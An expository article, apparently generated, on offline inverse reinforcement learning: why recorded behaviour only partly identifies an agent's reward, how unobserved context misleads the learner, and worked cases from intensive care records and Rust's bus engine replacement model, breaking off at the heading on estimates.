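# Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Unobserved Context: When Logged Behaviour Identifies the Goal

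## What recorded choices can and cannot reveal about a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the goal of an agent (a person, firm or machine) from its behaviour. The learner, an analyst or an algorithm, looks for a reward function that would make the behaviour sensible. A reward function gives a number for how much the agent values each action in each situation. Stuart Russell described the problem to machine-learning researchers in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. Economists had been estimating nearly the same models since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the two literatures together in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

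A learner that only has to copy the agent can fit its behaviour directly, without inferring the reward. The reward matters when circumstances change. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily and hardly varied the rate, so past data give little direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. In a 2022 study that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other taxes.

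Two features of real data make the inference harder. Many learners work offline, from a fixed record of situations and actions that they cannot add to. The agent has also often acted on unobserved context, meaning something the record leaves out. But even a complete record leaves part of the goal undetermined, and it helps to identify that part before considering either difficulty.

### Rewards, policies and long-run value

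The usual model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward r(s,a), and the world moves to a new state s' with a probability that depends only on s and a. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With β = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about a third of the weight of the same reward now. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the learner looks for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner estimates the policy by counting actions in the record, then tries to infer the reward from it.

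The simplest assumption about the agent, that it always takes the best action, leaves the reward almost entirely undetermined. A constant reward makes all actions equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour, and Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no further observation of such an agent can rule it out. Strict optimality also fits real records badly, because people in the same recorded state take different actions.

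Much current work therefore assumes a soft-optimal agent, whose action probabilities rise exponentially with long-run value:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,b), with the sum running over all actions b.

Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s, meaning the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[V(s')], where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,b).

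V(s) is a smoothed maximum. It is at least the value of the best action and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Under this rule, better actions are more likely, and every action has a nonzero probability.

Machine-learning researchers derive the rule by assuming that the agent gets a bonus for keeping its behaviour random. Economists assume instead that the agent always takes the best action, but that its tastes receive a random shock at every step, which the agent sees and the learner does not. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that both sets of assumptions lead to the same policy and the same distribution of records, so the learner cannot use these records to tell them apart.

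Taking logarithms of the rule gives the equation on which everything else rests:

log π(a|s) − log π(a'|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a').

If the agent takes a with probability 0.71 and a' with probability 0.29, the learner can conclude that a is worth 0.9 more than a' in the long run. The learner cannot determine either action's absolute value, or how much of the 0.9 comes immediately and how much comes later.

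The unit of that 0.9 is a convention. A more general version of the rule divides every Q by a temperature, which sets how random the agent is. Doubling both the temperature and all the rewards leaves every probability unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) follows the standard practice of setting the temperature to 1. It also takes the discount factor as known, because choices reveal it only with extra assumptions or data.

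However long the record, it leaves n numbers in the reward undetermined, one for each of the n states. With k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) make this argument in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

### Potential shaping

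The free numbers enter the reward in a precise way. Pick any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[h(s')] − h(s).

This reward subtracts h(s) whenever the agent acts in a state s and adds the discounted h of the next state. Along any path, these terms cancel except for the h of the starting state. The value of every plan from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of plans stays the same. Ng and colleagues introduced this change in 1999 under the name potential shaping.

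The main theorem of the subject is that two rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy, under the same transition probabilities and discount factor, exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Kang traces the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Cao and colleagues proved it for agents with a randomness bonus, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extended it from finite sets of states and actions to general spaces.

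Subtracting h(s) from every Q(s,a) gives long-run values that satisfy the equations under r'. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the differences between actions do not change, and neither do the probabilities. Conversely, if two rewards give the same probabilities, their long-run values have the same differences between actions, so in each state they can differ only by a number h(s) that does not depend on the action. Substituting this into the equation for Q and solving for the reward gives the formula for r'. Such rewards are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict exactly the same record. The reward is therefore not identifiable, because even unlimited data would not determine it uniquely. It is partially identified, because the data narrow it to a set.

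An example world has two states, L and R, and in each the agent can "stay" or "move" to the other. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent earns 1 for every step it begins in R and 0 for every step it begins in L, whichever action it takes. We then shape this reward with h(L) = 0 and h(R) = 10.

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward | Long-run value, true | Long-run value, shaped | Probability under both |
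|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, stay | 0 | 0 | 11.17 | 11.17 | 0.29 |
| L, move | 0 | 9 | 12.07 | 12.07 | 0.71 |
| R, stay | 1 | 0 | 13.07 | 3.07 | 0.71 |
| R, move | 1 | −9 | 12.17 | 2.17 | 0.29 |

The agent behaves identically under the two rewards, even though they look like different goals. One rewards being in R, while the other rewards setting out from L and penalises leaving R. The behaviour is the same because the better action in each state leads by 0.9 under either reward.

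Suppose the door out of L later jams, so that an agent choosing "move" in L stays there. An agent with the true reward should now stay in R, because leaving would trap it in L. Staying is worth 10 in discounted reward and leaving is worth 1. An agent that maximises the shaped reward instead leaves R, receiving −9 once, and then receives 9 at every step in L by choosing "move". This plan is worth −9 + 0.9 × 90 = 72, against 0 for staying in R. At each step in R, a soft-optimal agent leaves about 4 percent of the time with the true reward and more than 99.9 percent of the time with the shaped reward.

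Some of the freedom in h is harmless. If h is the same in every state, shaping only adds a constant to the reward, which changes no choice in this model. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that constants are harmless only where the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. An agent that collects a bonus at each step and can decide when to stop has a reason to prolong the episode.

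Attaching rewards to completed transitions is not enough to prevent the jammed-door failure. Under this scheme, an agent would receive the 9 only for arriving in R and would earn nothing for a failed move. Potential shaping in this form preserves optimal policies in every environment, as Cao and colleagues recall from the 1999 work. But no move out of L failed in the record, so the data do not constrain the reward for a failed move, and the learner may assign it any number. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For every state and action whose transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any expected value in the new environment.

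They also prove that any compatible reward will do if the learner only wants an optimal policy for the environment that produced the record. Van der Laan and colleagues extend this result to comparisons between policies the agent never followed. For example, starting from L, a plan that moves to R and stays there beats a plan that never moves by 9 under both the true reward and the shaped one. Using log π(a|s) as the reward also gives 9. These results all require the original transition probabilities and discount factor.

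### Fixing the reward of one action

To predict behaviour in a changed environment, the learner has to choose among the equivalent rewards. The usual device in economics is an anchor action: in every state the learner declares the reward of one action to be known, often zero. That supplies exactly the n missing numbers. (Observing the agent in several sufficiently different environments can do much of the same work.)

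Kang sets out how the rest follows when the anchor's reward is zero. The log-probabilities give the long-run value of every action relative to the anchor. In each state the value V must then satisfy

V(s) = β E[V(s') after the anchor action] − log π(anchor|s),

and this equation has a single solution. With V in hand, the learner obtains Q for every action and subtracts the discounted future to get each immediate reward.

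In the two-state world, a learner might reasonably assume that staying is neutral and set the reward for "stay" to zero in both states. The equation then gives V(L) = 12.41 and V(R) = 3.41, and the reward for moving is 9 in L and −9 in R, which is the shaped reward from the table. This anchor is wrong because the true reward for staying in R is 1, but the error can't be detected from the fit. The model reproduces all four probabilities exactly, then fails when the door jams. Setting the reward for "move" to zero instead would also be wrong, since a step that begins in R has a reward of 1 even if the agent leaves. With that anchor, the learner would infer a reward for staying of −0.47 in L and 0.47 in R, and would correctly predict that the agent stays in R. Both anchors fit the recorded choices equally well.

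Researchers disagree about how much the choice of anchor matters. Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction, arguing that it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" because a wrong anchor can spoil predictions about new circumstances even when the model fits the data perfectly. Kang's description holds as long as the learner stays within the recorded environment, where a model with any anchor can fit any policy. But Rawat and Rust seem clearly right when the learner wants to predict what happens after the environment changes, because the anchor is then a factual claim about the agent's reward that cannot be tested with the recorded data.

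When the agent can quit, as a reader can give up on a serial, a plausible anchor is the assumption that quitting yields no further payoff. In many settings, though, no action has an obviously known payoff in every state, so the choice of anchor is a guess.

### When the learner cannot try anything

So far we have assumed that the learner knows where every action leads. The learner also assumes that the agent it observes, called the expert, behaves near-optimally. An online learner can find out where actions lead by trying them or by asking the expert what it would do in a new state. An offline learner can do neither, so it faces the coverage problem. If the expert never took some action in some state, the consequences of that action there remain unknown, and a longer record of the same behaviour does not help.

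The soft-optimal model tends to obscure the problem of actions missing from the record. It gives every action some positive probability, so unlimited data would eventually contain every action in every state the agent can reach. But at temperature 1, the agent takes an action worth 10 less than the best one only about once for every 22,000 times it takes the best one, so a record of ordinary size will usually not include that action.

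Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, work out what can be learned in the harder case where the expert always takes the same action in a given state. They aim to recover the feasible reward set, meaning every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal, rather than a single reward. Earlier definitions required the expert to be optimal in every state, including states it never enters. Lazzati and colleagues drop this requirement because an offline learner has no evidence about what the expert would do in those states.

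Even so, whether a reward belongs to the set depends on where the untried actions lead, and many sets of transition probabilities may agree with the record. Rewards that make the expert optimal under all of them form an inner set and are certainly feasible. Rewards that make the expert optimal under at least one of them form an outer set, and any reward outside it is ruled out. Rewards in the outer set but not the inner one stay undecided. The paper's algorithm, PIRLO, also allows for error in the estimated transition probabilities, which makes this sorting reliable with limited data. The paper uses it to check human-readable rewards against highway driving data.

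Lazzati and colleagues prove that when the record contains only the expert's own actions, every reward in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative in the same state. A learner can therefore never be sure that the expert gave up immediate reward for a later gain, which is the kind of motive that distinguishes planning from habit.

The two-state world shows why. Suppose moving out of L carries a penalty of 0.5, and the expert always moves from L and always stays in R. Moving is worthwhile because R gives a reward of 1 at every step. But the record contains no instance of staying in L, so for all the learner knows, staying there also leads to R at the next step, without the penalty. If so, moving would be a mistake, so the learner cannot count the true reward as certainly feasible. A reward for doing whatever the expert did passes this test.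 The authors observe that inverse reinforcement learning then comes close to plain imitation and inherits its limits.

To fix this, the learner needs to know where untried actions lead. Once it knows this for an action that leads somewhere different from the expert's own, the inner set can again contain rewards under which the expert accepts a sacrifice. In the example, learning that staying in L leaves the agent in L is enough. The expert's record alone cannot provide this information, but it might come from a second record of someone who tried a wider range of actions, or from knowledge of the environment that doesn't depend on the data.

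### Circumstances missing from the record

The state in a Markov decision process should include everything the agent acted on, but recorded states often leave some of it out. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that when a learner omits part of the state, the inferred reward can include the effects of the agent's beliefs, the constraints it faced, or how cases were selected for the data. The review's underlying point is that choices reveal payoffs only relative to the information and options the agent had.

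The calculations above assumed that the agent's expectations matched the true transition probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. Without that assumption, the learner must infer both the reward and the agent's beliefs from one policy. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues that behaviour only partially identifies the agent's model of how the world works. When the reward is known, the learner can instead use behaviour to infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis in which the reward is hardly in doubt, since a server wants to win the game, so the researchers could infer what servers believed from their choice of serve.

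Missing information can take several forms, with very different consequences. For example, a driver might choose each morning between a bridge that is shut one day in ten and a longer road.

If neither the driver nor the learner can know about a closure in advance, it cannot influence the driver's choice. Both treat it as a 0.1 probability of a long delay on the bridge. The learner can then infer the driver's goal as before, provided that closures don't last so long that the driver can predict today's delay from yesterday's.

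Sometimes the learner has information that the agent lacked. For example, it may have the road authority's log of closures, which the driver never saw. If the learner includes closures in the state, it will find that the driver heads for a closed bridge as readily as for an open one, and may wrongly infer that the driver does not mind delay. The learner can avoid this error by leaving out the log and explaining the choice using only what the driver could have known. This takes no additional data, but the learner must be right about what the driver knew, which is not always easy.

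The hard case, and the one that matters for the rest of this subject, arises when the driver hears about the closure on the radio but the record holds only the route and the travel time. The learner sees the driver take the long road one day in ten without a recorded reason and infers a weak preference for the bridge every day, when the driver had a strong preference each morning for one route or the other. Informed drivers also avoid the bridge whenever it is shut, so every recorded crossing is quick. A learner that relies on these data will predict that someone sent over the bridge every morning never meets a delay. The closure is a hidden confounder, an unobserved context that affects both the action and its result. The economists' random taste shocks are also context that the agent sees and the record omits, but they are drawn independently at each step and don't change the consequences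 of actions, which is why the soft-optimal formula can account for them.

An unobserved context can mislead a learner even when it knows every transition probability. In the example of L and R with working doors, suppose that half the agents earn 1 per step in R and the other half earn 1 per step in L. An agent's preference is its hidden type, a context that stays fixed for that individual. The record lists single steps over a long period without saying who took them. Each agent spends 71 percent of its time in the state it prefers, so most steps that begin in L come from agents who prefer L. In the pooled data, agents leave each state 41 percent of the time. If the reward for staying is fixed at zero, the reward that fits these frequencies exactly has a penalty of 0.36 for moving in either direction and no preference between the two states. Yet no agent dislikes moving, and every agent prefers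 one state to the other. A learner who could follow individuals over time would notice that the same agents keep going back to R, which the pooled record cannot show.

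## Intensive care records that omit what the doctors saw

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how a missing variable can make good doctors look careless. In their example, treatment A is best for the 25 percent of patients on a ward who have low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for everyone else. The doctors check each patient's blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the dataset of their decisions omits blood pressure.

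The patients look identical in the learner's data, and a quarter of them received A. If the choice has no later consequences, the soft-optimal rule gives B an inferred reward ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than A's for every patient. A policy that maximises this reward gives everyone B and so mistreats a quarter of the patients. A policy that copies the recorded frequencies, giving A to a random quarter of patients, does even worse. It mistreats three quarters of the low-pressure patients and a quarter of the others, or 37.5 percent in all. Giving everyone B also does more harm where low pressure is more common, mistreating 40 percent of patients at a hospital where 40 percent have it.

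The record fits two explanations equally well. B may be better for everyone, with the doctors erring a quarter of the time, or the doctors may always be right and the record may be missing a variable. Giving everyone B would improve care in the first case but harm one patient in four in the second. Adding outcomes to the record might not show which explanation is correct, because low-pressure patients may be sicker to begin with. Those who received A could then fare worse than the rest even though A was right for them.

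### The smallest change that makes the doctors right

Benac and colleagues assume the doctors can be trusted and ask how much information must then be missing from the record. Their method, minimum-perturbation inverse reinforcement learning, has two phases.

In the first phase, the learner fits one reward r(x,a) to all episodes (for example, patient stays), where x is the recorded part of the state and a is the action. This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with the soft-optimal model. The learner has no model of where actions lead, so it makes the long-run values satisfy their equation only approximately, on the recorded transitions.

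In the second phase, the learner freezes this shared reward and gives each episode n its own addition to it:

r_n(x,a) = r(x,a) + Σ κ(x,μ_k) z_n(k,a), with the sum running over a set of centres μ_k.

Each κ is a bell-shaped weight that equals 1 at its centre and falls towards 0 for observations far from it. The coefficient z_n(k,a) therefore raises or lowers the reward of action a for observations near centre k. The learner adjusts the coefficients to match the actions in the episode, subject to a penalty that grows with their absolute values, whose sum is the size of the perturbation. Another penalty keeps the unperturbed policy close to the one from the first phase, so that a better match has to come from the perturbation.

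The size is meaningful because the form of the weights is fixed. If the learner could also set a multiplier for z, doubling it and halving every coefficient would halve the size without changing the behaviour. The penalty counts each coefficient once per episode, however many decisions it influences, because a single missing fact about a patient may affect treatment all day.

In the blood-pressure example, suppose the learner must assign a probability of 99 percent to the treatment each patient received. The reward for that treatment must then exceed the reward for the other by ln 99 ≈ 4.6. The shared reward already favours B by 1.1, so the difference must change by 3.5 for a patient who received B and by 5.7 for a patient who received A. The average size of the change across patients is 4.0.

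### Simulations and hospital data

Benac and colleagues first tested the method on simulated navigation tasks, where they knew what the record left out. In one task, an agent enters a central region and turns left or right according to a hidden yes-or-no variable, but the record contains only its position. Two other versions add a second turn, which depends on the same variable in one and on an independent variable in the other.

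They then used a simulator of a slow-growing brain tumour, in which a doctor decides each month, for up to 30 months, whether to give chemotherapy. The full state contains the drug concentration, three measurements of tumour tissue and the month. The researchers hid different parts of this state from the learner. The navigation tasks and the simulator each supplied 500 episodes.

The real data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patient records from a Boston hospital. The researchers selected 1,684 intensive care stays by adults with hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure), which gave about 100,000 recorded steps. Every hour the doctors could give a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), intravenous fluid, both or neither. The full record has the time and 14 clinical variables, including blood pressure.

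| What the learner sees | Actions matched by shared reward | Actions matched with perturbations | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: position, one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation: position, two turns, one hidden variable | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation: position, two turns, two hidden variables | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Tumour: all but one tissue measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
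| Tumour: month and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Tumour: month only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |
| Intensive care: time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| Intensive care: time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |

The navigation percentages cover only the regions where the agent turns. Elsewhere, the shared reward alone matched more than 99 percent of actions. The perturbations grew with the amount of hidden information rather than the number of turns. A second turn that depended on the same variable did not make them larger, while an independent one more than doubled their size. The perturbations also fell into two or four clusters that matched the hidden contexts. In the tumour simulator, a learner that saw only the month made most of its errors around months 3, 9 and 22, and the large perturbations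 appeared near those months.

Benac and colleagues compare their matching figure of about 90 percent on the hospital data with the 50 to 60 percent that earlier methods reached on this task, but the comparison gives little indication of which method would better predict a doctor's next decision. With 30 centres and four actions, each stay has 120 adjustable coefficients, but an average stay has only about 60 recorded decisions. The learner also fits the coefficients to the same treatments that it then matches, and it has no perturbation for a patient whose treatments it has not seen.

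The sizes are more informative because they changed as a measure of missing information should. Adding weakly predictive variables to the time barely changed the size, while adding all the recorded variables more than halved it. Some of the fall could still come from the weights. A weight centred on a particular hour covers every patient at that hour, whereas one defined over 15 variables covers only patients with similar readings, so the same coefficient affects different sets of decisions. The researchers also used only one set of episodes per experiment and gave no error bars, so it's hard to say how precise the figures are.

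### What a large or small perturbation means

The size measures missing information only if the doctors were near-optimal. In a second ward, blood pressure might be irrelevant and doctors might pick A for a random quarter of their patients. The record would look the same as before and the method would again give 4.0, even though nothing useful is missing. Researchers studying bail decisions have developed tests for error that allow for private information, but these tests require data on outcomes as well as decisions.

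Even if the doctors were competent, the perturbation might not represent a fact about the patient. Because it changes the reward, it could equally reflect differences in the doctors' goals, such as some being more reluctant than others to use vasopressors. Benac and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the reward differs between episodes only because of the missing information.

The size depends on the chosen settings. The researchers fixed the temperature of the soft-optimal rule at 0.3 throughout. At that temperature, the average size in the blood-pressure example is 1.2 instead of 4.0, with the same doctors and patients. Requiring a 90 percent match instead of 99 percent lowers the original 4.0 to 1.6. Sizes are therefore useful for comparing versions of one dataset under fixed settings, as in the hospital experiment, but there is no threshold above which a record is too incomplete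 to use.

A small perturbation seems to justify less confidence in later analyses than Benac and colleagues suggest, because its size reflects how often the missing variable changes a decision, not how much harm follows from ignoring it. If only 1 percent of patients had low pressure, the shared reward would already give B a probability of 99 percent. Only the few patients who received A would need a perturbation, and the average size would be about 0.09, even though giving those patients B might kill them.

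The method also doesn't recover the doctors' goal. The shared reward stays frozen, so in the example it still favours B by 1.10 for everyone. The perturbations are a warning not to trust that reward, and may indicate where in the record the problem is, but they don't identify the missing variable as blood pressure. Work based on causal graphs instead examines when a learner can imitate the agent despite the omission, which requires assumptions about how the hidden variable acts.

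### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from errors

If the hospital started recording blood pressure, the records would show that all patients with low blood pressure receive A. The learner still could not determine from the decisions whether A is right for them or whether the doctors share a mistaken belief about it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is completely general.

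They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into a policy, and it includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Their theorem states that for every policy π and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. To prove it, they choose the planner that produces π for every reward.

The result holds even if the learner knows the environment and the entire policy, so more data would not help. Observing the agent in many environments can remove much of the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it need not help here, because the unknown planner may make different errors in each. Acting on a guess about the reward is also risky. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, note that any policy an assistant follows will, under some reward, have a shortfall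 at least half as large as the worst possible. Without assumptions about the planner, observed behaviour cannot rule out that reward.

A planner that ignores its reward looks contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. By this measure, several useless explanations are among the simplest:

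- The agent has no goal (its reward is always zero), and its planner always produces π.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 otherwise, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour contain a program for π, since running the planner on the reward produces π. Each of the explanations above needs only that program and a few extra lines, so in a reasonable programming language none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation.

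Preferring simpler explanations also does not distinguish a reward from its opposite. If the sign of the reward is reversed in any explanation and the planner is instructed to reverse it back, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is only slightly longer. The behaviour of a doctor who is good at healing patients can therefore also be explained as that of a doctor who wants to harm them but plans very badly.

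Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the sensible explanation, the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's goals and biases, is considerably more complex than the useless ones. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account of bias would have to specify how strong such effects are for each person and product. The argument is not entirely convincing, because human behaviour is itself very complex, and the shortest program for it may well work through the person's actual goals and biases. In that case the sensible explanation would be about as short as any. But the useless explanations and the reversed one would still be only a few lines longer, and that margin is too small to rely on in a hospital.

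When behaviour doesn't reveal an agent's goal, evidence about how the agent decides could help. In an example from the paper, a poker player called Alice matches her opponent's bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will win, or she may want to please her opponent and think, from his confident manner, that she will lose. A learner could tell which if it knew whether she was attending to the cards or to the opponent. For doctors, interviews or written notes might provide this evidence, although the learner would have to trust and interpret them.

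### Assuming some competence

People often agree when they judge one another's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Some later experiments suggest that a fairly weak assumption of this kind helps a lot in inferring goals.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated agents moving around small grids with rewards on some squares. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations and some misjudged the chance of slipping off course. The learner used a neural network as the planner and trained it together with the rewards on 8,000 examples of behaviour. When the network was first trained to imitate an optimal agent, the inferred rewards led to 86 percent of the best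 possible score on average, compared with about 3 percent without this initial training. The initial training builds in the assumption that the agents are close to optimal, but the learner could still adjust the planner to fit their biases.

The assumption of competence was true of most of these simulated agents, and each kind of agent planned the same way on every grid. Both conditions are harder to check with people. The learner also saw all the information the agents used, so the experiment shows that assuming competence can help with unknown biases but does not test whether it helps with missing context.

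A learner can also make explicit how much competence it assumes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the learner sets a limit ε for each agent and keeps only the rewards under which that agent falls short of the optimum by at most ε. With several agents, it keeps the rewards that satisfy every limit, so adding an agent can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can narrow to rewards under which the truly best behaviour is optimal, even if no agent in the record behaves optimally, provided that the agents' behaviour is varied enough and the limits are accurate. Setting a limit too strictly may exclude the true reward, and setting it too generously excludes few rewards.

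Applying this approach to the blood-pressure record shows why competence has to be judged by what the doctors knew. Suppose the rewards for A and B add up to 1, and the learner assumes that the doctors fall short by at most 0.1. The doctors choose A a quarter of the time, so if B is better, they lose a quarter of its advantage over A. That advantage can therefore be at most 0.4. If the learner instead assumes that the doctors are perfect, without allowing for information missing from the record, the advantage must be zero. It then concludes that the two treatments are equally good for everyone, which is wrong for every patient on the ward.

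### Sepsis records that include the context

When the context is in the record, the learner can make the reward depend on it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) gives each patient a context c that stays fixed during treatment. The reward for a state s is f(c)·φ(s), where φ(s) lists features of the state and f(c) gives the weight of each feature for that kind of patient. The learner infers f from many patients and can then compute a reward for a new patient. With blood pressure as the context, it could learn that treatment A suits low-pressure patients and treatment B suits the others, and this would still hold if the proportion of low-pressure patients changed.

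They tested this on 14,591 records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from an earlier version of the same hospital database. The context consisted of seven facts, including age, weight and whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start. For patients it had not trained on, the learner had to match which of five vasopressor dose levels the doctors chose every four hours. It matched 83.7 percent of choices when f was a neural network and 45.2 percent when f was linear. Behavioural cloning, which copies actions without inferring a reward, matched 73.1 percent using the same contexts.

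Belogolovsky and colleagues take the results as a sign that doctors tailor treatment to the patient. That is plausible, but they did not run their own method without the context. They compare it with two methods from *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019), which reached 80 and 79 percent on similar data. The gap is small, and the methods differ in other ways. The linear version's low score shows that having the context is not enough if the learner uses it badly.

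The choice of states may also have made the doctors look more consistent under the fitted model. Their behaviour looked random with respect to some measurements, so the researchers asked clinicians which ones mattered. They then looked for a way to group patient readings into states so that the same patient rarely received different treatments in the same state. The grouping therefore assumes consistent doctors before any learning begins. This assumption is reasonable, but it makes the doctors' consistency under the model less informative.

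Other researchers have tried to infer doctors' goals from intensive care records without a separate context. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, looked for rewards that clinicians could read and check. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, searched instead for recorded situations in which doctors made very different choices. Those are the first places to look for a missing variable, although the doctors may simply disagree.

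In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) tried to infer what doctors consider when they take patients off a ventilator or adjust their sedation. Their first algorithm compared average features of the doctors' treatment with those of candidate policies, but it did not converge. They attributed this to features such as the length of stay and the number of intubations, which also depend on the patient's personal situation, shortages in intensive care wards and individual doctors' preferences. They switched to a Bayesian method, which weighs possible rewards by how probable they make the recorded actions, and concluded that doctors pay more attention to stable heart and breathing rates than to oxygen levels.

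In these records, a doctor who takes a patient off the ventilator early because someone else needs the bed would look like a doctor who cares less about oxygen. The Bayesian method produced an answer, but it used no more information about bed shortages than the algorithm that failed.

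## Bus engine replacement with hidden types of bus

Hidden context is easier to study when one person repeatedly makes the same yes-or-no decision than in intensive care, which involves many doctors, thousands of patients and more circumstances than any database holds. Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided every month whether to replace each bus's engine. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) used Zurcher's records to infer how he weighed the price of a replacement against the cost of running an old engine.

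Operations researchers usually start from the costs and work out the best replacement rule. Rust instead inferred the costs from replacement decisions, which he called the "inverse" problem. His paper became a standard example of dynamic discrete choice.

### Zurcher's records and Rust's model

Zurcher supplied monthly odometer readings and a maintenance diary for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. On average he replaced an engine after five to six years and a little over 200,000 miles, but the mileage at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300.

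Rust fitted the model to the 104 newest buses. Replacing an engine cost about $9,500 on the 67 buses bought from 1979 onwards and about $7,500 on the 37 bought in 1975. Zurcher nevertheless replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles sooner on average. Presumably their running costs rose faster with mileage, since otherwise he had no reason to replace the more expensive engines sooner.

In the model, the state x is the mileage since the last replacement. Keeping the engine costs c(x) for the month. Replacing it costs a fixed amount RC plus c(0), the running cost of a new engine, and resets the mileage to zero. The function c covers maintenance, fuel, insurance and Zurcher's estimate of the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. Rust had no data on breakdowns or monthly maintenance costs, so he could infer only the total.

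If only mileage mattered, Zurcher's best policy would be to replace every engine above a certain threshold and keep the rest. But his replacements range from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, so no single threshold fits them. Rust assumed that Zurcher knew something about each bus that the records omit, such as a worrying noise or a backlog in the workshop. The model represents this information as a random shock to the value of each action, which Zurcher sees before he decides. Adding a random error to the threshold rule instead would contradict the assumption that he optimises, because he would then be departing from the optimum at random.

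### Why the hidden shock does no harm

The records therefore omit part of the context of every decision, but the learner can still infer the costs because of an assumption called conditional independence. Given the current mileage, earlier shocks carry no information about the current shock. Next month's mileage also depends on this month's mileage and decision, but not on the shock.

Together, the two parts mean that once Zurcher knows the mileage and has made his decision, knowing the current shock doesn't help him predict the future. So the long-run values Q(x,keep) and Q(x,replace), which exclude the current shock, depend only on mileage. The second part also lets the learner estimate how mileage builds up by counting transitions in the record, without correcting for what Zurcher knew.

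The learner also has to know the distribution of the shocks. Rust used the extreme value distribution, for which the difference between two independent shocks has a simple formula. Zurcher replaces the engine when Q(x,replace) plus its shock exceeds Q(x,keep) plus its shock, and the probability of this is

P(replace | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(Q(x,keep) − Q(x,replace))).

This is the soft-optimal policy for two actions.

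The shocks even help the learner, because they make the replacement rate at each mileage reflect how close the decision was. The learner can use these rates to estimate the shape of c and the replacement cost. Without the shocks, Zurcher's behaviour would reveal only the threshold, and one number can determine at most one parameter of the cost function.

Rust's algorithm tries values for the costs, solves Zurcher's planning problem for each, and keeps the values that make the recorded decisions most probable. Each trial took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

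### The estimates

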